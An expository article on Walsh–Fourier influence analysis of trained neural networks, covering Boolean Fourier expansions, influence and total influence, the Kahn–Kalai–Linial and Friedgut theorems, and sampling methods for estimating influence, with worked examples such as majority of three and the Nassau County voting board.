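# Walsh–Fourier influence analysis of trained neural networks: sparse input dependence and dense parameters

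## A trained network as a function of plus and minus ones

Walsh–Fourier influence analysis is a way to find which inputs a trained neural network's output depends on, using the network's behaviour rather than its weights. The analyst treats the network as a function whose inputs are each +1 or −1, writes that function as a sum of simple terms, and calculates from those terms how much each input matters. The central measure, influence, is roughly how often the output changes when one input flips. The mathematics comes from theoretical computer science, where the standard text is *Analysis of Boolean Functions* by O'Donnell (2021).

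Looking only at a network's weights can lead to the wrong conclusion about which inputs it depends on. Tamamori (2026), in *Quantization robustness from dense representations of sparse functions*, studied an associative memory, a network that stores patterns and recovers them from corrupted copies. The network had 100 neurons, each in state +1 or −1, and stored 300 random patterns. Tamamori compressed the trained weights in two ways. With every weight rounded to one of four values, a network started from a stored pattern still reproduced every neuron's correct state. Setting the smallest 10% of the weights to zero, however, significantly reduced accuracy. So the network seems to need nearly all of its weights, though not their exact values. Yet when Tamamori measured how much each neuron's state affects a given neuron's next state, the dependence looked concentrated on a subset of the inputs.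 Tamamori calls this combination "sparse function, dense representation".

### Functional sparsity and parameter density

Functional sparsity means that an output depends appreciably on few of its inputs. It is a property of the function itself, which is the table that pairs each possible input with an output. Parameter density means that most of a network's parameters are non-zero and needed, so it describes one particular way of writing the function down.

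A non-zero weight may not be needed. For example, a neuron that outputs the sign of 5x₁ + x₂ + x₃ has three non-zero weights, but with ±1 inputs the last two terms are too small to change the sign, so deleting them doesn't affect the output. Tamamori's pruning test is therefore better evidence of density than a count of non-zero weights would be.

In Tamamori's memory the two properties do not even concern the same list of things. The sign of the following quantity, the neuron's potential, sets its next state:

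h(s) = α₁K(s, ξ¹) + α₂K(s, ξ²) + … + α₃₀₀K(s, ξ³⁰⁰)

Here s is the current state of all 100 neurons, each ξ is a stored pattern, and K is a similarity score that shrinks as s and the pattern differ in more places. Each α is a dual variable, a learned weight attached to one stored pattern. A neuron has 100 inputs and 300 dual variables, none of which belongs to a single input. An α of zero would therefore remove a pattern from the sum without removing any input.

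Many weight settings give the same function. Swingler points out in *Opening the Black Box* that reordering a trained network's hidden units, along with their weights, gives a network that looks different but behaves identically. A layer of ten hidden units has 3,628,800 orderings. According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), reordering preserves the function with any activation function, but rescaling does so only with some. ReLU units pass on positive values and output zero otherwise, so doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. This fails with sigmoid or tanh units. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes the space of weights as partitioned into classes, each containing all the settings that give one function.

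Reordering and rescaling never turn a zero weight into a non-zero one, so they cannot make a sparse set of weights dense, but having more units than the function requires can. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) separately classifies the symmetries that these extra units create. For instance, splitting a hidden unit's outgoing weight between two copies of the unit adds parameters without changing the function. A pruning test therefore applies only to the weights tested, so a sharp loss of accuracy after pruning does not rule out another setting with fewer non-zero weights that computes the same function.

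### From network to Boolean function

A Boolean function, in the sense used here, is a function whose inputs are each +1 or −1. Its output may be ±1 or any real number. Turning a trained network into one takes three steps:

1. Fix the weights at their trained values.
2. Choose one output. A network with ten output neurons becomes ten functions, and Swingler analyses them one at a time.
3. Keep the output's real value, or take only its sign.

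With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible input strings, so the function is a finite table with one row for each string. For Tamamori's 100 neurons, the table has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows. The rest of the analysis depends only on this table, so any two weight settings that compute the same function will give the same results.

The third step can change the answer. In the earlier example, 5x₁ + x₂ + x₃, the real value depends on all three inputs, but the sign depends only on x₁. Swingler keeps the real value, which suits regression and classifiers whose outputs lie between zero and one. Tamamori introduces the neuron's potential as a real-valued function but then counts how often its sign changes, which makes sense for a memory where only the sign determines the next state.

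### The Walsh expansion

Every Boolean function f is a polynomial in its inputs. For any input string a = (a₁, …, aₙ), the product of the factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 over i = 1, …, n is 1 when x equals a and 0 otherwise, because the factor is 1 wherever x and a agree and 0 wherever they differ. Multiplying this product by f(a) and summing over all strings a gives a polynomial that equals f on every input.

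Expanding the brackets leaves only products of distinct inputs, because the square of +1 or −1 is always 1 and any repeated input drops out. This gives the Walsh expansion:

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x), summed over all subsets S of the inputs

The symbol χ_S is the product of the inputs whose indices are in S, so χ for the set {1, 3} is x₁x₃, and χ for the empty set is the constant 1. The number f̂(S) is the Walsh coefficient of that product. O'Donnell calls the expansion of f in these products the Fourier expansion, and Bun (2022) notes in *Basics of Boolean Fourier Analysis* that the transform from table to coefficients is also called the Walsh–Hadamard transform.

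Each χ_S computes a parity, with value +1 when an even number of the inputs in S are −1, and −1 when an odd number are. There are 2ⁿ such products, one for every subset, which is also the number of rows in the table.

These products are useful because they are orthogonal when the inputs are uniformly random, that is, independent fair coin flips. This means that the product of two different basis functions averages to zero. For example, multiplying x₁x₂ by x₂x₃ gives x₁x₃, since x₂² = 1, and x₁x₃ averages to zero because it is equally likely to be +1 or −1. In general, when we multiply the basis functions for S and T, the inputs that the two sets share cancel, leaving the product of the inputs that lie in just one of them. If S and T differ, at least one input remains, and a product of independent fair coin flips averages to zero. If S and T are the same set, everything cancels and the average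 is 1.

A formula for the coefficients follows at once. Multiply the expansion of f by χ_S and average over all inputs. Every term vanishes except the one for S itself, which leaves

f̂(S) = average of f(x) χ_S(x) over all 2ⁿ inputs

A Walsh coefficient is therefore a kind of correlation between the output and one parity. By the formula, the table of f determines every coefficient, so the expansion is unique. Computing the coefficients requires only inputs and their outputs, not the weights.

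Squaring the expansion and averaging gives Parseval's identity. The cross terms again vanish, and the result is

average of f(x)² = sum of all f̂(S)²

If f takes only the values ±1, then f² is always 1, so the squared coefficients sum to 1 and can be treated as shares of the function. For a real-valued f, they sum to the mean of f². Without the empty-set term, which is the square of f's mean, they sum to the variance of f.

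Parseval's identity also implies that dropping terms from the expansion produces a mean squared error equal to the sum of their squared coefficients. O'Donnell adds a bound for ±1 functions. If that sum is ε, the sign of the remaining expansion disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs, because the squared error is at least 1 wherever the sign is wrong.

The analysis above assumes uniform random inputs. When inputs are correlated, the products are generally no longer orthogonal and the formulas fail. The coefficients describe the network over the whole table, including rows unlike anything in its training data. Swingler therefore draws test inputs from the entire input space, to study the network's function rather than the data set.

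### Majority of three, worked in full

The majority function of three inputs outputs whichever sign occurs more often. A single neuron with weights 1, 1, 1 computes it by taking the sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃. A neuron with weights 2, 2, 3 also computes it, since any two of those weights add up to more than the third. The table compares the output with three of the eight basis functions. It writes each input string as three signs, so ++− means that x₁ and x₂ are +1 and x₃ is −1.

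| Basis function | Strings where it equals the output | Strings where it differs |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | +++, ++−, +−+, −+−, −−+, −−− | −++, +−− |
| x₁x₂ | +++, ++−, +−−, −+− | +−+, −++, −−+, −−− |
| x₁x₂x₃ | +++, −−− | ++−, +−+, −++, +−−, −+−, −−+ |

Multiplying the output by a basis function gives +1 where the two are equal and −1 where they differ. The coefficient is therefore the number of strings in the second column minus the number in the third, divided by eight. For x₁ this is (6 − 2)/8, or 1/2, and by symmetry x₂ and x₃ have the same coefficient. The product x₁x₂ equals the output on four strings and differs on four, so its coefficient is zero, as are those of the other two pairs. For x₁x₂x₃ the result is (2 − 6)/8, or −1/2. The output itself is +1 on half the strings, so the constant term is zero. Altogether:

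majority(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2

Without the cubic term, the formula would give 3/2 when all three inputs are +1 and 1/2 when exactly two are. Subtracting x₁x₂x₃/2 corrects both values to 1. The four coefficients also satisfy Parseval's identity, since each has size 1/2 and their squares, 1/4 each, add up to 1.

### Degree, and what counts as simple

A term's degree is the number of inputs multiplied together in it, and a function's degree is the highest degree among its terms with non-zero coefficients. Majority of three has degree 3, with three quarters of its squared weight on degree 1 (three coefficients, each with a square of 1/4) and one quarter on degree 3. Among Swingler's test functions, counting how many inputs are on has degree 1, because each input contributes separately. Scoring the left–right symmetry of a small image has degree 2, because the score compares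 pixels in pairs.

Researchers usually call low-degree functions simple. In *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, Yang and Salman (2019) treat degree as the Boolean counterpart of frequency and count a function as simple if its low-degree terms approximate it well, though they grant that this notion is imperfect. The analogy with frequency is good because a product of fifty inputs changes sign whenever any one of them flips, so it oscillates across the table much faster than a single input does.

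Low-degree functions also take less time to learn. With 100 inputs, only 5,051 terms have degree 2 or less. O'Donnell shows that if nearly all of a ±1 function's weight lies on degrees up to k, a learner can estimate the coefficients up to that degree from random examples and recover a close approximation. The time this takes grows roughly as nᵏ, while the time to fill in the whole table grows as 2ⁿ.

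The most important link for functional sparsity is a theorem in the same book that a function with ±1 output and degree at most k depends on at most k·2^(k−1) inputs, however many it has. The limit is 4 inputs for degree 2 and 12 for degree 3. A function that depends on only a few of its inputs is called a junta, so a ±1 function with exact low degree must be a junta.

The theorem does not cover real-valued outputs. Swingler's counting function, for example, has the lowest possible degree but depends on every input. The theorem also fails if a little weight sits at higher degrees. The majority function of n inputs has 99% of its weight below a fixed degree no matter how large n grows, yet all n inputs matter equally. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) offers the intuition that lower-degree functions either use fewer variables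 or combine them more simply, but only using fewer variables is functional sparsity. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) treats weight on low degrees as one sense of simplicity and dependence on few inputs as a stricter one.

A function with a short expansion can also lack functional sparsity. The parity of all n inputs has a single non-zero coefficient, but flipping any input changes its value. Functional sparsity depends on which inputs appear in the terms that contribute most to the sum of squared coefficients. An input's influence is the sum of the squared coefficients of all the terms containing it.

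## How the influence of an input is defined

For a function with ±1 output, this sum of squared coefficients is also a probability. Draw all n inputs at random, as independent fair coin flips, and then flip input i. The influence of input i is the probability that the output changes:

Infᵢ(f) = probability that f(x) ≠ f(x′), where x′ is x with input i flipped

The influence of an input is the fraction of all 2ⁿ strings on which flipping that input changes the output. O'Donnell calls the input pivotal on those strings. In the majority function of three inputs, flipping x₁ changes the output exactly when x₂ and x₃ disagree. This happens on half the strings, so x₁ has influence 1/2.

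### Why the flip probability equals a sum of squared coefficients

Let dᵢ(x) be half the change in output, (f(x) − f(x′))/2. Flipping xᵢ reverses the sign of every product χ_S that contains xᵢ and leaves all the other products alone. When we subtract f(x′) from f(x), the terms without xᵢ cancel and the terms with xᵢ double. Halving the result gives

dᵢ(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x), summed over the sets S that contain i

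Parseval's identity, applied to dᵢ, then gives

average of dᵢ(x)² = Σ f̂(S)², summed over the sets S that contain i

The argument so far works for any output. If the output is ±1, then f(x) and f(x′) either agree or differ by 2, so dᵢ(x) is 0 or ±1. Its square is 1 where input i is pivotal and 0 elsewhere, so the average of the square is the probability that flipping input i changes the output. In the expansion of majority of three, x₁ appears in two terms, each with a squared coefficient of 1/4, so the sum is again 1/2.

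Measuring the influence of input i requires flipping its value every time. Redrawing the value uniformly at random leaves it unchanged half the time, which halves the measured influence.

### Origins in voting and coin-flipping

O'Donnell credits the measure to the geneticist Penrose, who introduced it in 1946 to describe the power of a voter. The lawyer Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965 and sued the board of Nassau County, New York, after proving that its voting system gave some towns no influence. The board's six voters had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58 of the 115 to pass. Any two of the three largest voters could pass a motion, since they had at least 31 + 28 = 59 votes together. One of them and all three smaller voters had at most 31 + 21 + 2 + 2 = 56. The outcome was therefore decided by a majority of the three largest voters, who each had influence 1/2, and the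 other three, including the one with 21 votes, had influence 0.

Ben-Or and Linial brought influence into computer science in 1985 with a problem about cheating. Suppose a fixed rule combines n people's coin tosses into one shared coin flip, or n people's votes into a choice between two candidates, and some of the people may be corrupt. Ben-Or and Linial asked which fair rule gives a corrupt person or group the least control over the result. If the rule is monotone, meaning that an extra vote for a candidate never hurts that candidate, then bribing one voter shifts the average output by exactly that voter's influence.

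In *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions*, Kahn, Kalai and Linial used the link between influence and Walsh coefficients to answer the question for single participants. Their functions output 0 or 1 instead of ±1, which halves every coefficient except the constant term, so their formula for influence has an extra factor of 4. They also define the influence of a group of inputs as the probability that the output is still undecided after all other inputs are set at random. For a group of one, this is the flip probability.

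### Four standard examples

| Function | When one input is pivotal | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator, f = x₁ | always for x₁, never for the others | 1 for x₁, 0 for the rest |
| Parity of n inputs | always | 1 for every input |
| AND of 10 inputs | when the other nine are all true | 1/512 for every input |
| Majority of 99 inputs | when the other 98 split 49 to 49 | about 0.080 for every input |

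Flipping one input of a 10-input AND changes the output only if the other nine are all true, so with fair coin flips as inputs, its influence is 1/2⁹, or 1/512. Flipping one vote in a 99-voter majority changes the result only if the other 98 votes split evenly, so its influence is the number of even splits divided by 2⁹⁸, which is about 0.0804. O'Donnell's approximation for large n, √(2/π)/√n, gives 0.0802.

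An input can have a small influence and still matter to the function. AND depends on all ten of its inputs, but it is true for only one of the 1,024 possible input strings, so flipping an input rarely changes the output. The variance of the output is about 0.0039, and each input's influence is half of that. An input's influence on a ±1 output cannot exceed the output's variance, so it helps to know the variance of each output before comparing the influences on them. Majority of 99 has influences of only 0.08 even though its variance is 1, because many inputs share control of the output.

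### Why first-degree coefficients are not enough

The first-degree coefficient f̂({i}) is the correlation between the output and input i alone. It equals half the average signed change in output as xᵢ goes from −1 to +1, so upward and downward changes can cancel, and the coefficient alone can miss some of the input's influence.

Take the function that outputs −1 if three inputs are all equal and +1 otherwise:

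f(x) = (1 − x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2

Its first-degree coefficients are all zero, so no single input correlates with the output. Yet x₁ appears in two terms, each with a squared coefficient of 1/4, so its influence is 1/2. Flipping x₁ changes the output whenever x₂ and x₃ agree, but increasing x₁ raises the output as often as it lowers it. Parity is a more extreme case, with no first-degree terms and influence 1 for every input.

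For ±1 outputs, O'Donnell shows that the absolute value of f̂({i}) is at most Infᵢ(f). The two are equal exactly when raising xᵢ never increases the output for some settings of the other inputs and decreases it for others. The sign of a weighted sum meets this condition because raising xᵢ moves the sum in the direction of its weight, so the first-degree coefficients are enough to determine the influences for a single neuron of that kind. The condition is not guaranteed to hold for a network with hidden layers or for a kernel memory like Tamamori's.

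### Two versions for a real output

When a network's output is a real number h, there are two natural ways to define influence, and they can give very different answers.

- **Squared influence of h** is the average of ((h(x) − h(x′))/2)². By the argument above, it equals the sum of ĥ(S)² over all sets S that contain i.
- **Flip probability of sign(h)** is the ordinary influence of the ±1 function that keeps only the sign. Its Walsh formula uses the coefficients of sign(h), which are generally different from those of h.

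Suppose h = 10x₁ + x₂ + x₃, where each input is ±1. Flipping an input changes h by twice its weight, so half the change has size 10 for x₁ and 1 for x₂ and x₃, and the squared influences are 100, 1 and 1. The sign of h is always the sign of x₁, because x₂ + x₃ is at most 2 in size. The probabilities that flipping each input changes the sign of h are therefore 1, 0 and 0.

In that example, taking the sign removes two inputs. It can also make inputs more equal. With h = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃, the squared influences are 9, 4 and 4, but the sign of h is the majority of the three inputs, so all three flip probabilities are 1/2. No general rule determines whether h or its sign will look sparser. The only relation that always holds is that an input with zero squared influence on h also has zero influence on its sign.

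Squared influence can exceed 1, so it is not a probability, and multiplying h by 10 multiplies it by 100. A large value can come from a few strings on which h changes by a very large amount, whereas the flip probability counts every string equally. O'Donnell also describes squared influence as the variance of h when xᵢ varies and the other inputs are fixed, averaged over those other inputs.

Haris and colleagues define influence in the squared form in their work on transformers, so their numbers are on a different scale from Tamamori's counts of sign changes.

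### A weighted sum followed by a sign

Many artificial neurons output the sign of w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, which lets us relate the influence of each input to the weights. Let R be the sum of all the terms except wᵢxᵢ. Ignoring ties, flipping xᵢ changes the sign of the total exactly when |R| < |wᵢ|. On random inputs, R has mean zero and variance σ², the sum of the other squared weights.

If many inputs contribute to R and none dominates, the central limit theorem makes R approximately normal. Its density near zero is then about 1/(σ√(2π)). For a flip to matter, R must fall in an interval of width 2|wᵢ| around zero, so multiplying the two gives

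Infᵢ ≈ √(2/π) · |wᵢ|/σ

When every weight is a small part of the total, σ is nearly the same for every input, and influences are proportional to the absolute weights. Setting all the weights to 1 gives the formula for majority. *Central Limit Theorem and Majority* (Bun, 2022) uses the central limit theorem in the same way to estimate the sum of majority's influences.

To test the approximation on unequal weights, we can raise one weight in a majority of 99 from 1 to 3. The approximation gives a flip probability of 0.242 for the heavy input and 0.077 for each of the others. Exact counting gives 0.238 and 0.077, a ratio of about 3.1. The squared influences of the same weighted sum are 9 and 1, so squared influence makes this neuron look more dependent on its heavy input than the flip probability does.

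The approximation needs two conditions:

1. The weight must be small compared with σ. If R is exactly normal and |wᵢ| is half of σ, the formula gives 0.40 where the true value is 0.38. If |wᵢ| equals σ, it gives 0.80 where the true value is 0.68.
2. R must be spread smoothly over the interval around zero. This fails when R is made up of a few large terms. In Nassau County, the formula would give the voter with 21 votes an influence of about 0.32, when the true value was zero.

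Adding a constant offset b to the sum multiplies all the small influences by roughly the same factor, e^(−b²/2σ²), so they remain proportional to the absolute weights.

A neuron of this kind with many weights of similar size therefore cannot have a sparse influence profile. A sparse function with dense parameters must arise another way, such as from a few weights large enough to outweigh the rest, or from a potential that isn't a weighted sum of the inputs. The potential in Tamamori's memory isn't a weighted sum of the inputs, so the sizes of its dual variables do not determine the influences through this formula.

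### Total influence

Total influence, I(f), is the sum of the influences of all inputs. For a ±1 output it is the average number of pivotal inputs on a random string, which is why many papers call it average sensitivity. It also has a Walsh formula. A term with k inputs contributes its squared coefficient to k different influences, so

I(f) = Σ |S| f̂(S)², summed over all sets S

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. For a ±1 output the squared coefficients sum to 1, and total influence is the average degree of the expansion, weighted by those squares.

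A dictator has total influence 1, parity of n inputs has n, AND of 10 inputs has about 0.02, and majority of 99 has about 7.96. Total influence gives little information about how the influence is distributed across inputs. The parity of eight out of 99 inputs has total influence 8, almost the same as majority, but the other 91 inputs have no influence.

If a function's output is ±1, each input has influence at most 1, so if its total influence is above k, it must depend on more than k inputs.

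The Poincaré inequality gives a lower limit:

Var(f) ≤ I(f)

The variance is the sum of the squared coefficients of all the non-constant terms. Total influence counts each of these squares at least once, so it is at least as large as the variance. This inequality also holds for real outputs if squared influence is used. A ±1 function is balanced if it outputs each value equally often. Its variance is then 1, so its total influence is at least 1 and at least one of its n inputs has influence 1/n or more. With 100 inputs, this guarantees only that some input has an influence of at least 0.01, which is compatible with any degree of sparsity.

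### The Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem

Kahn and colleagues improved this guarantee by a logarithmic factor. Their theorem states that there is a constant c > 0 such that every function f of n inputs with ±1 output has an input with influence at least

c · Var(f) · (log n)/n

According to O'Donnell, the best known constant approaches 1/2 for large n when the logarithm is natural. For a balanced function with n = 100, the bound would be about 0.023.

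The theorem shows that every balanced function has at least one input with influence of order (log n)/n or more, and this bound cannot be improved except in its constant. Ben-Or and Linial had already constructed the tribes function, which divides the inputs into groups of roughly log n and outputs true if the inputs in at least one group are all true. *More on the influence of variables on boolean functions* (Cherniavsky and Rudra, 2005) reports, from a lecture by Linial, that every input of tribes has influence of order (log n)/n.

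The theorem guarantees that at least one input has influence somewhat greater than 1/n, but the other inputs may be just as influential. Tribes and majority both satisfy it with all inputs equally influential, so the theorem does not predict a concentrated influence profile in a trained network.

A second version is more informative when total influence is very low. If a balanced function has total influence K, some input has influence at least (9/K²) · 9^(−K). At K = 1 the bound is 1, so the function must be a dictator or its negation. At K = 2 the bound is 0.028, slightly above the average influence of 0.02 in a function of 100 inputs. At K = 3 it is 0.0014, far below the average of 0.03 for 100 inputs, so it adds nothing.

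The theorem also implies that in any monotone election that isn't already very lopsided, a candidate can be almost certain of winning by bribing a group of order n/log n voters. A function can have a small controlling group like this without being sparse, because it may also depend on the voters outside the group. In a majority vote, for example, a group much larger than √n can almost always decide the result by voting together, although all n voters have equal influence.

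The theorem does not extend to real-valued outputs when influence is defined by squared change. O'Donnell's counterexample is the sum (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n, cut off at −1 and +1. Flipping one input changes this output by at most 2/√n. Squared influence averages the square of half that change, so it is at most 1/n for every input, yet the variance does not shrink as n grows. *On the maximal L1 influence of real-valued boolean functions* (Young and Pfister, 2024) recovers the logarithmic factor for bounded functions by averaging the absolute change instead of its square. In O'Donnell's example, that average is of order 1/√n, well above (log n)/n.

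*Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) states that every polynomial of degree d on n bits with values between 0 and 1 has an input whose influence is at least polynomial in Var/d, a bound that doesn't weaken as n grows. This had been an open question since 2008. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) presents a proof found by an AI research system at the company Physical Superintelligence. The guarantee is again for one input, and the polynomial may still depend on many others.

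### Friedgut's junta theorem

The theorem that comes closest to functional sparsity is due to Friedgut (1998), in *Boolean Functions With Low Average Sensitivity Depend On Few Coordinates*. It states that there is a constant C such that, for every function f with ±1 output and every ε between 0 and 1, some function g depending on at most

2^(C · I(f)/ε)

inputs agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of the strings. In other words, a function with low total influence is close to a junta. The theorem allows f itself to depend on every input, as long as most of them rarely matter.

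The exponential makes the result hard to use on a small network. Keller and Lifshitz (2017), in *Approximation of Biased Boolean Functions of Small Total Influence by DNF's*, bound the number of inputs by O(2^(M/ε)) for total influence at most M and disagreement on a fraction ε of strings. A balanced function has total influence at least 1, so if the hidden constant is 1 and ε is 0.1, the bound is at least 2¹⁰, or 1,024 inputs. This doesn't restrict a neuron with only 100 inputs. Haris and colleagues likewise find the bound too loose to explain the concentration they measure in language models.

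No proof can remove the exponential, because the tribes function has total influence of only order log n, spread equally over all n inputs. *Towards a Proof of the Fourier–Entropy Conjecture?* (2019) notes that both Friedgut's theorem and the Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem become trivial once total influence reaches about 100 log n.

Knowing more about the function can give a much smaller junta. For the sign of a weighted sum, O'Donnell derives a bound of about I(f)² inputs at a fixed small error, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is nearly the best possible, because majority has total influence of order √n and any good approximation to it needs a number of inputs proportional to n. For bounded real outputs, Dinur, Friedgut and colleagues (2006), in *On the Fourier tails of bounded functions over the discrete cube*, use the high-degree terms instead of total influence and show that if the squared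 coefficients above degree k sum to less than exp(−O(k² log k)), the function essentially depends on only 2^O(k) inputs.

These general bounds are unnecessary when every input's influence is known. If we keep a set J of inputs and redraw all the others at random, one at a time, each redraw changes a ±1 output with probability equal to half that input's influence. The chance that the final output differs from the original is therefore at most half the sum of the discarded influences. This bound holds on average over the redrawn values, so it also holds for at least one fixed choice of them. Fixing the discarded inputs at those values gives a function of J alone that disagrees with f on at most that fraction of strings.

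For example, if 90 of a neuron's 100 inputs have influences that add up to 0.1, some function of the other ten matches the neuron on at least 95% of uniformly random strings. The 95% figure holds only for that distribution. Because the bound on disagreement depends on the sum of the influences, many small influences can make it useless. If each of the 90 influences is 0.02, they add up to 1.8, and the bound is 90%. Errors in estimating many small influences can add up in the same way.

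## How influence is estimated in a trained network

An analyst can estimate the influence of an input bit by drawing random inputs, flipping that bit in each one and counting how often the output changes. This works on any network the analyst can run, whatever its architecture.

### Flipping one input at a time

For a network with n inputs and a ±1 output, the procedure is:

1. Draw a random string x by setting each input to +1 or −1 with a fair coin flip.
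2. Run the network on x and record the output.
3. Flip input 1, run the network again and note whether the output changed.
4. Restore input 1, then do the same for input 2, and so on up to input n.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until M strings have been drawn.

The estimated influence of input i is the number of times that flipping it changed the output, divided by the number of strings, M. Each string requires n + 1 runs of the network, so estimating the influence of all n inputs takes (n + 1)M runs. Drawing fresh strings for each input would take 2nM runs, almost twice as many.

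The same runs also give squared influence if the analyst records the real-valued outputs.

*Approximating power indices* (Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues, 2009) analysed this estimator for Banzhaf's measure of voting power. The method draws random coalitions that include a given voter and counts how often the coalition wins but would lose without that voter. This catches every change if the voting rule is monotone. A network may not be monotone, so the analyst has to count changes in both directions.

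Evaluating a flip takes little computation in Tamamori's memory. The similarity between a state and a stored pattern is exp(−0.02d), where d is the squared distance between them. Flipping one neuron changes d by 4, which multiplies the similarity by e^0.08 or e^−0.08, so updating all 300 similarities takes 300 multiplications. All 100 neurons use the same similarities with different dual variables, so one set of strings and flips can give the influence of every neuron on every neuron, 10,000 values in all.

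### How many random strings are enough

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. If we average M independent values between 0 and 1, the probability of missing the true mean by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Mε²). To keep this below δ for a single input, we need

M ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

In an influence profile, all n estimates have to be accurate at once. The probability that at least one of them misses is at most the sum of the n separate probabilities, so we allow each estimate a failure probability of δ/n:

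M ≥ ln(2n/δ)/(2ε²)

With 100 inputs, an error of 0.01 and 95% joint confidence, ln(2n/δ) is ln 4000, or 8.294. Dividing by 0.0002 gives about 41,000 strings per input. All the inputs can share the same strings, because adding up failure probabilities doesn't require the estimates to be independent. The total is then about 4.2 million runs of the network.

The number of inputs has little effect on M because it appears inside a logarithm. Estimating the influence of one input would take about 18,000 strings, and estimating all 10,000 influences in Tamamori's memory would take about 64,000. The error has a much larger effect, since reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies M by 100.

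Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, so M is often larger than necessary. Bachrach and colleagues tested the bound on simulated voting games with 10 to 13 voters, which are small enough for an exact calculation. About a quarter of the prescribed samples was typically enough to reach the required accuracy and confidence.

However, an absolute error of 0.01 may be too coarse. If 100 inputs have a total influence of 2, their average influence is only 0.02. When an influence is small, the relative standard error of its estimate is about one over the square root of the number of output changes observed, so 100 changes give a relative error of about 10%. For an input with influence 0.001, observing 100 changes takes about 100,000 strings.

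Total influence takes less computation to estimate. The analyst repeatedly picks a random string and one of its n inputs at random, then flips that input. The estimate is n times the fraction of flips that change the network's output. With 100 inputs and a total influence of 8, about 1,150 such pairs give a relative standard error of 10%. Ron, Rubinfeld and colleagues (2011) prove in *Approximating the influence of a monotone Boolean function in O(√n) query complexity* that for general functions no method can improve on this sampling by more than a constant factor.

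A faster method works for monotone functions. It starts from a random string, switches off randomly chosen inputs one after another, and compares only the first and last outputs. A monotone function's output can change at most once along such a path, so two evaluations test the whole series of flips. If a network isn't monotone, its output can change and then change back, and the comparison would miss both changes.

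### What zero flips can show

If flipping an input ever changes the output, the output depends on that input. Flipping an input with influence I leaves the output unchanged on all M sampled strings with probability (1 − I)^M, which falls to 5% when I is about 3/M. Seeing no changes therefore gives 95% confidence that the influence is below about 3/M, but it doesn't rule out dependence.

This detection limit is about 0.00007 with 41,000 strings and 0.003 with 1,000. For 95% joint confidence across 100 inputs, the numerator rises from 3 to ln(100/0.05), or about 7.6.

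A function can depend on inputs whose influence is far below the limit. In an AND of 20 inputs, each input has influence 1/2¹⁹, or about 0.000002. If a given input is flipped in 41,000 random strings, there is a 92% chance that the output never changes.

Bachrach and colleagues prove that any randomized method needs exponentially many queries to detect an influence that shrinks exponentially with n. Their proof uses functions in which an input matters only on a few randomly chosen strings, and it assumes that the analyst can only run the function. An analyst with access to the weights can sometimes prove that an influence is exactly zero, for example when every weight leaving an input is zero.

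### Computing the whole Walsh expansion

Influence is also a sum of squared Walsh coefficients, so another approach is to compute the coefficients first. The fast Walsh–Hadamard transform does this exactly, starting from the full table of 2ⁿ outputs. It handles one input at a time, pairing up the entries that differ only in that input and replacing each pair a, b with a + b and a − b. After all n inputs, dividing every entry by 2ⁿ gives the coefficients. For the majority of three inputs:

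| Stage | Entries |
|---|---|
| Outputs | 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, −1 |
| After pairing on x₃ | 2, 0, 0, 2, 0, 2, −2, 0 |
| After pairing on x₂ | 2, 2, 2, −2, −2, 2, 2, 2 |
| After pairing on x₁ | 0, 4, 4, 0, 4, 0, 0, −4 |
| After dividing by 8 | 0, ½, ½, 0, ½, 0, 0, −½ |

The first row lists the outputs for +++, ++−, +−+, +−−, −++, −+−, −−+ and −−−. The last row lists the coefficients of 1, x₃, x₂, x₂x₃, x₁, x₁x₃, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃. These coefficients match the expansion derived earlier.

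The transform takes n·2ⁿ additions and subtractions, while calculating each coefficient separately would take about 4ⁿ steps. For 20 inputs, the transform takes about 21 million steps and the network must be run about a million times, which is easily feasible. For 100 inputs, running the network on every combination of input values would take about 40 trillion years at a billion runs per second.

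Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, in *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-degree Spectral Bias*, computed the exact expansion of a 10-input network after every pass through its training data. They call running the full transform at every training step intractable for networks with more than 20 inputs.

An analyst who has the full table can find influences without the transform by comparing each row with the rows that differ from it in one input. The transform also shows which groups of inputs act together.

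### Estimating only the low-degree terms

For larger networks, Swingler estimates some of the coefficients from random strings, usually starting with the lowest degrees. Each estimate is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over the strings, which can be reused for every coefficient. The number of coefficients soon becomes a problem, because a network with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small image, has 306,936 coefficients of degree 2 and about 80 million of degree 3.

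The number of samples needed to estimate a coefficient to a fixed absolute error does not depend on its degree, although Swingler writes that the number needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with degree. According to *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025), if a function has values between −1 and 1, estimating any one of its coefficients to within ε, with failure probability at most δ, takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² queries. The bound is the same for every degree because f(x)χ_S(x) is always between −1 and 1. High-degree coefficients are harder to estimate only if they are smaller and so require a smaller ε.

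Influence estimates that omit higher-degree coefficients can be much too small. For the majority function on 99 inputs, each first-degree coefficient is 0.080 and its square is 0.0065. A sum of squares that stops at degree 1 therefore recovers only 8% of each input's influence.

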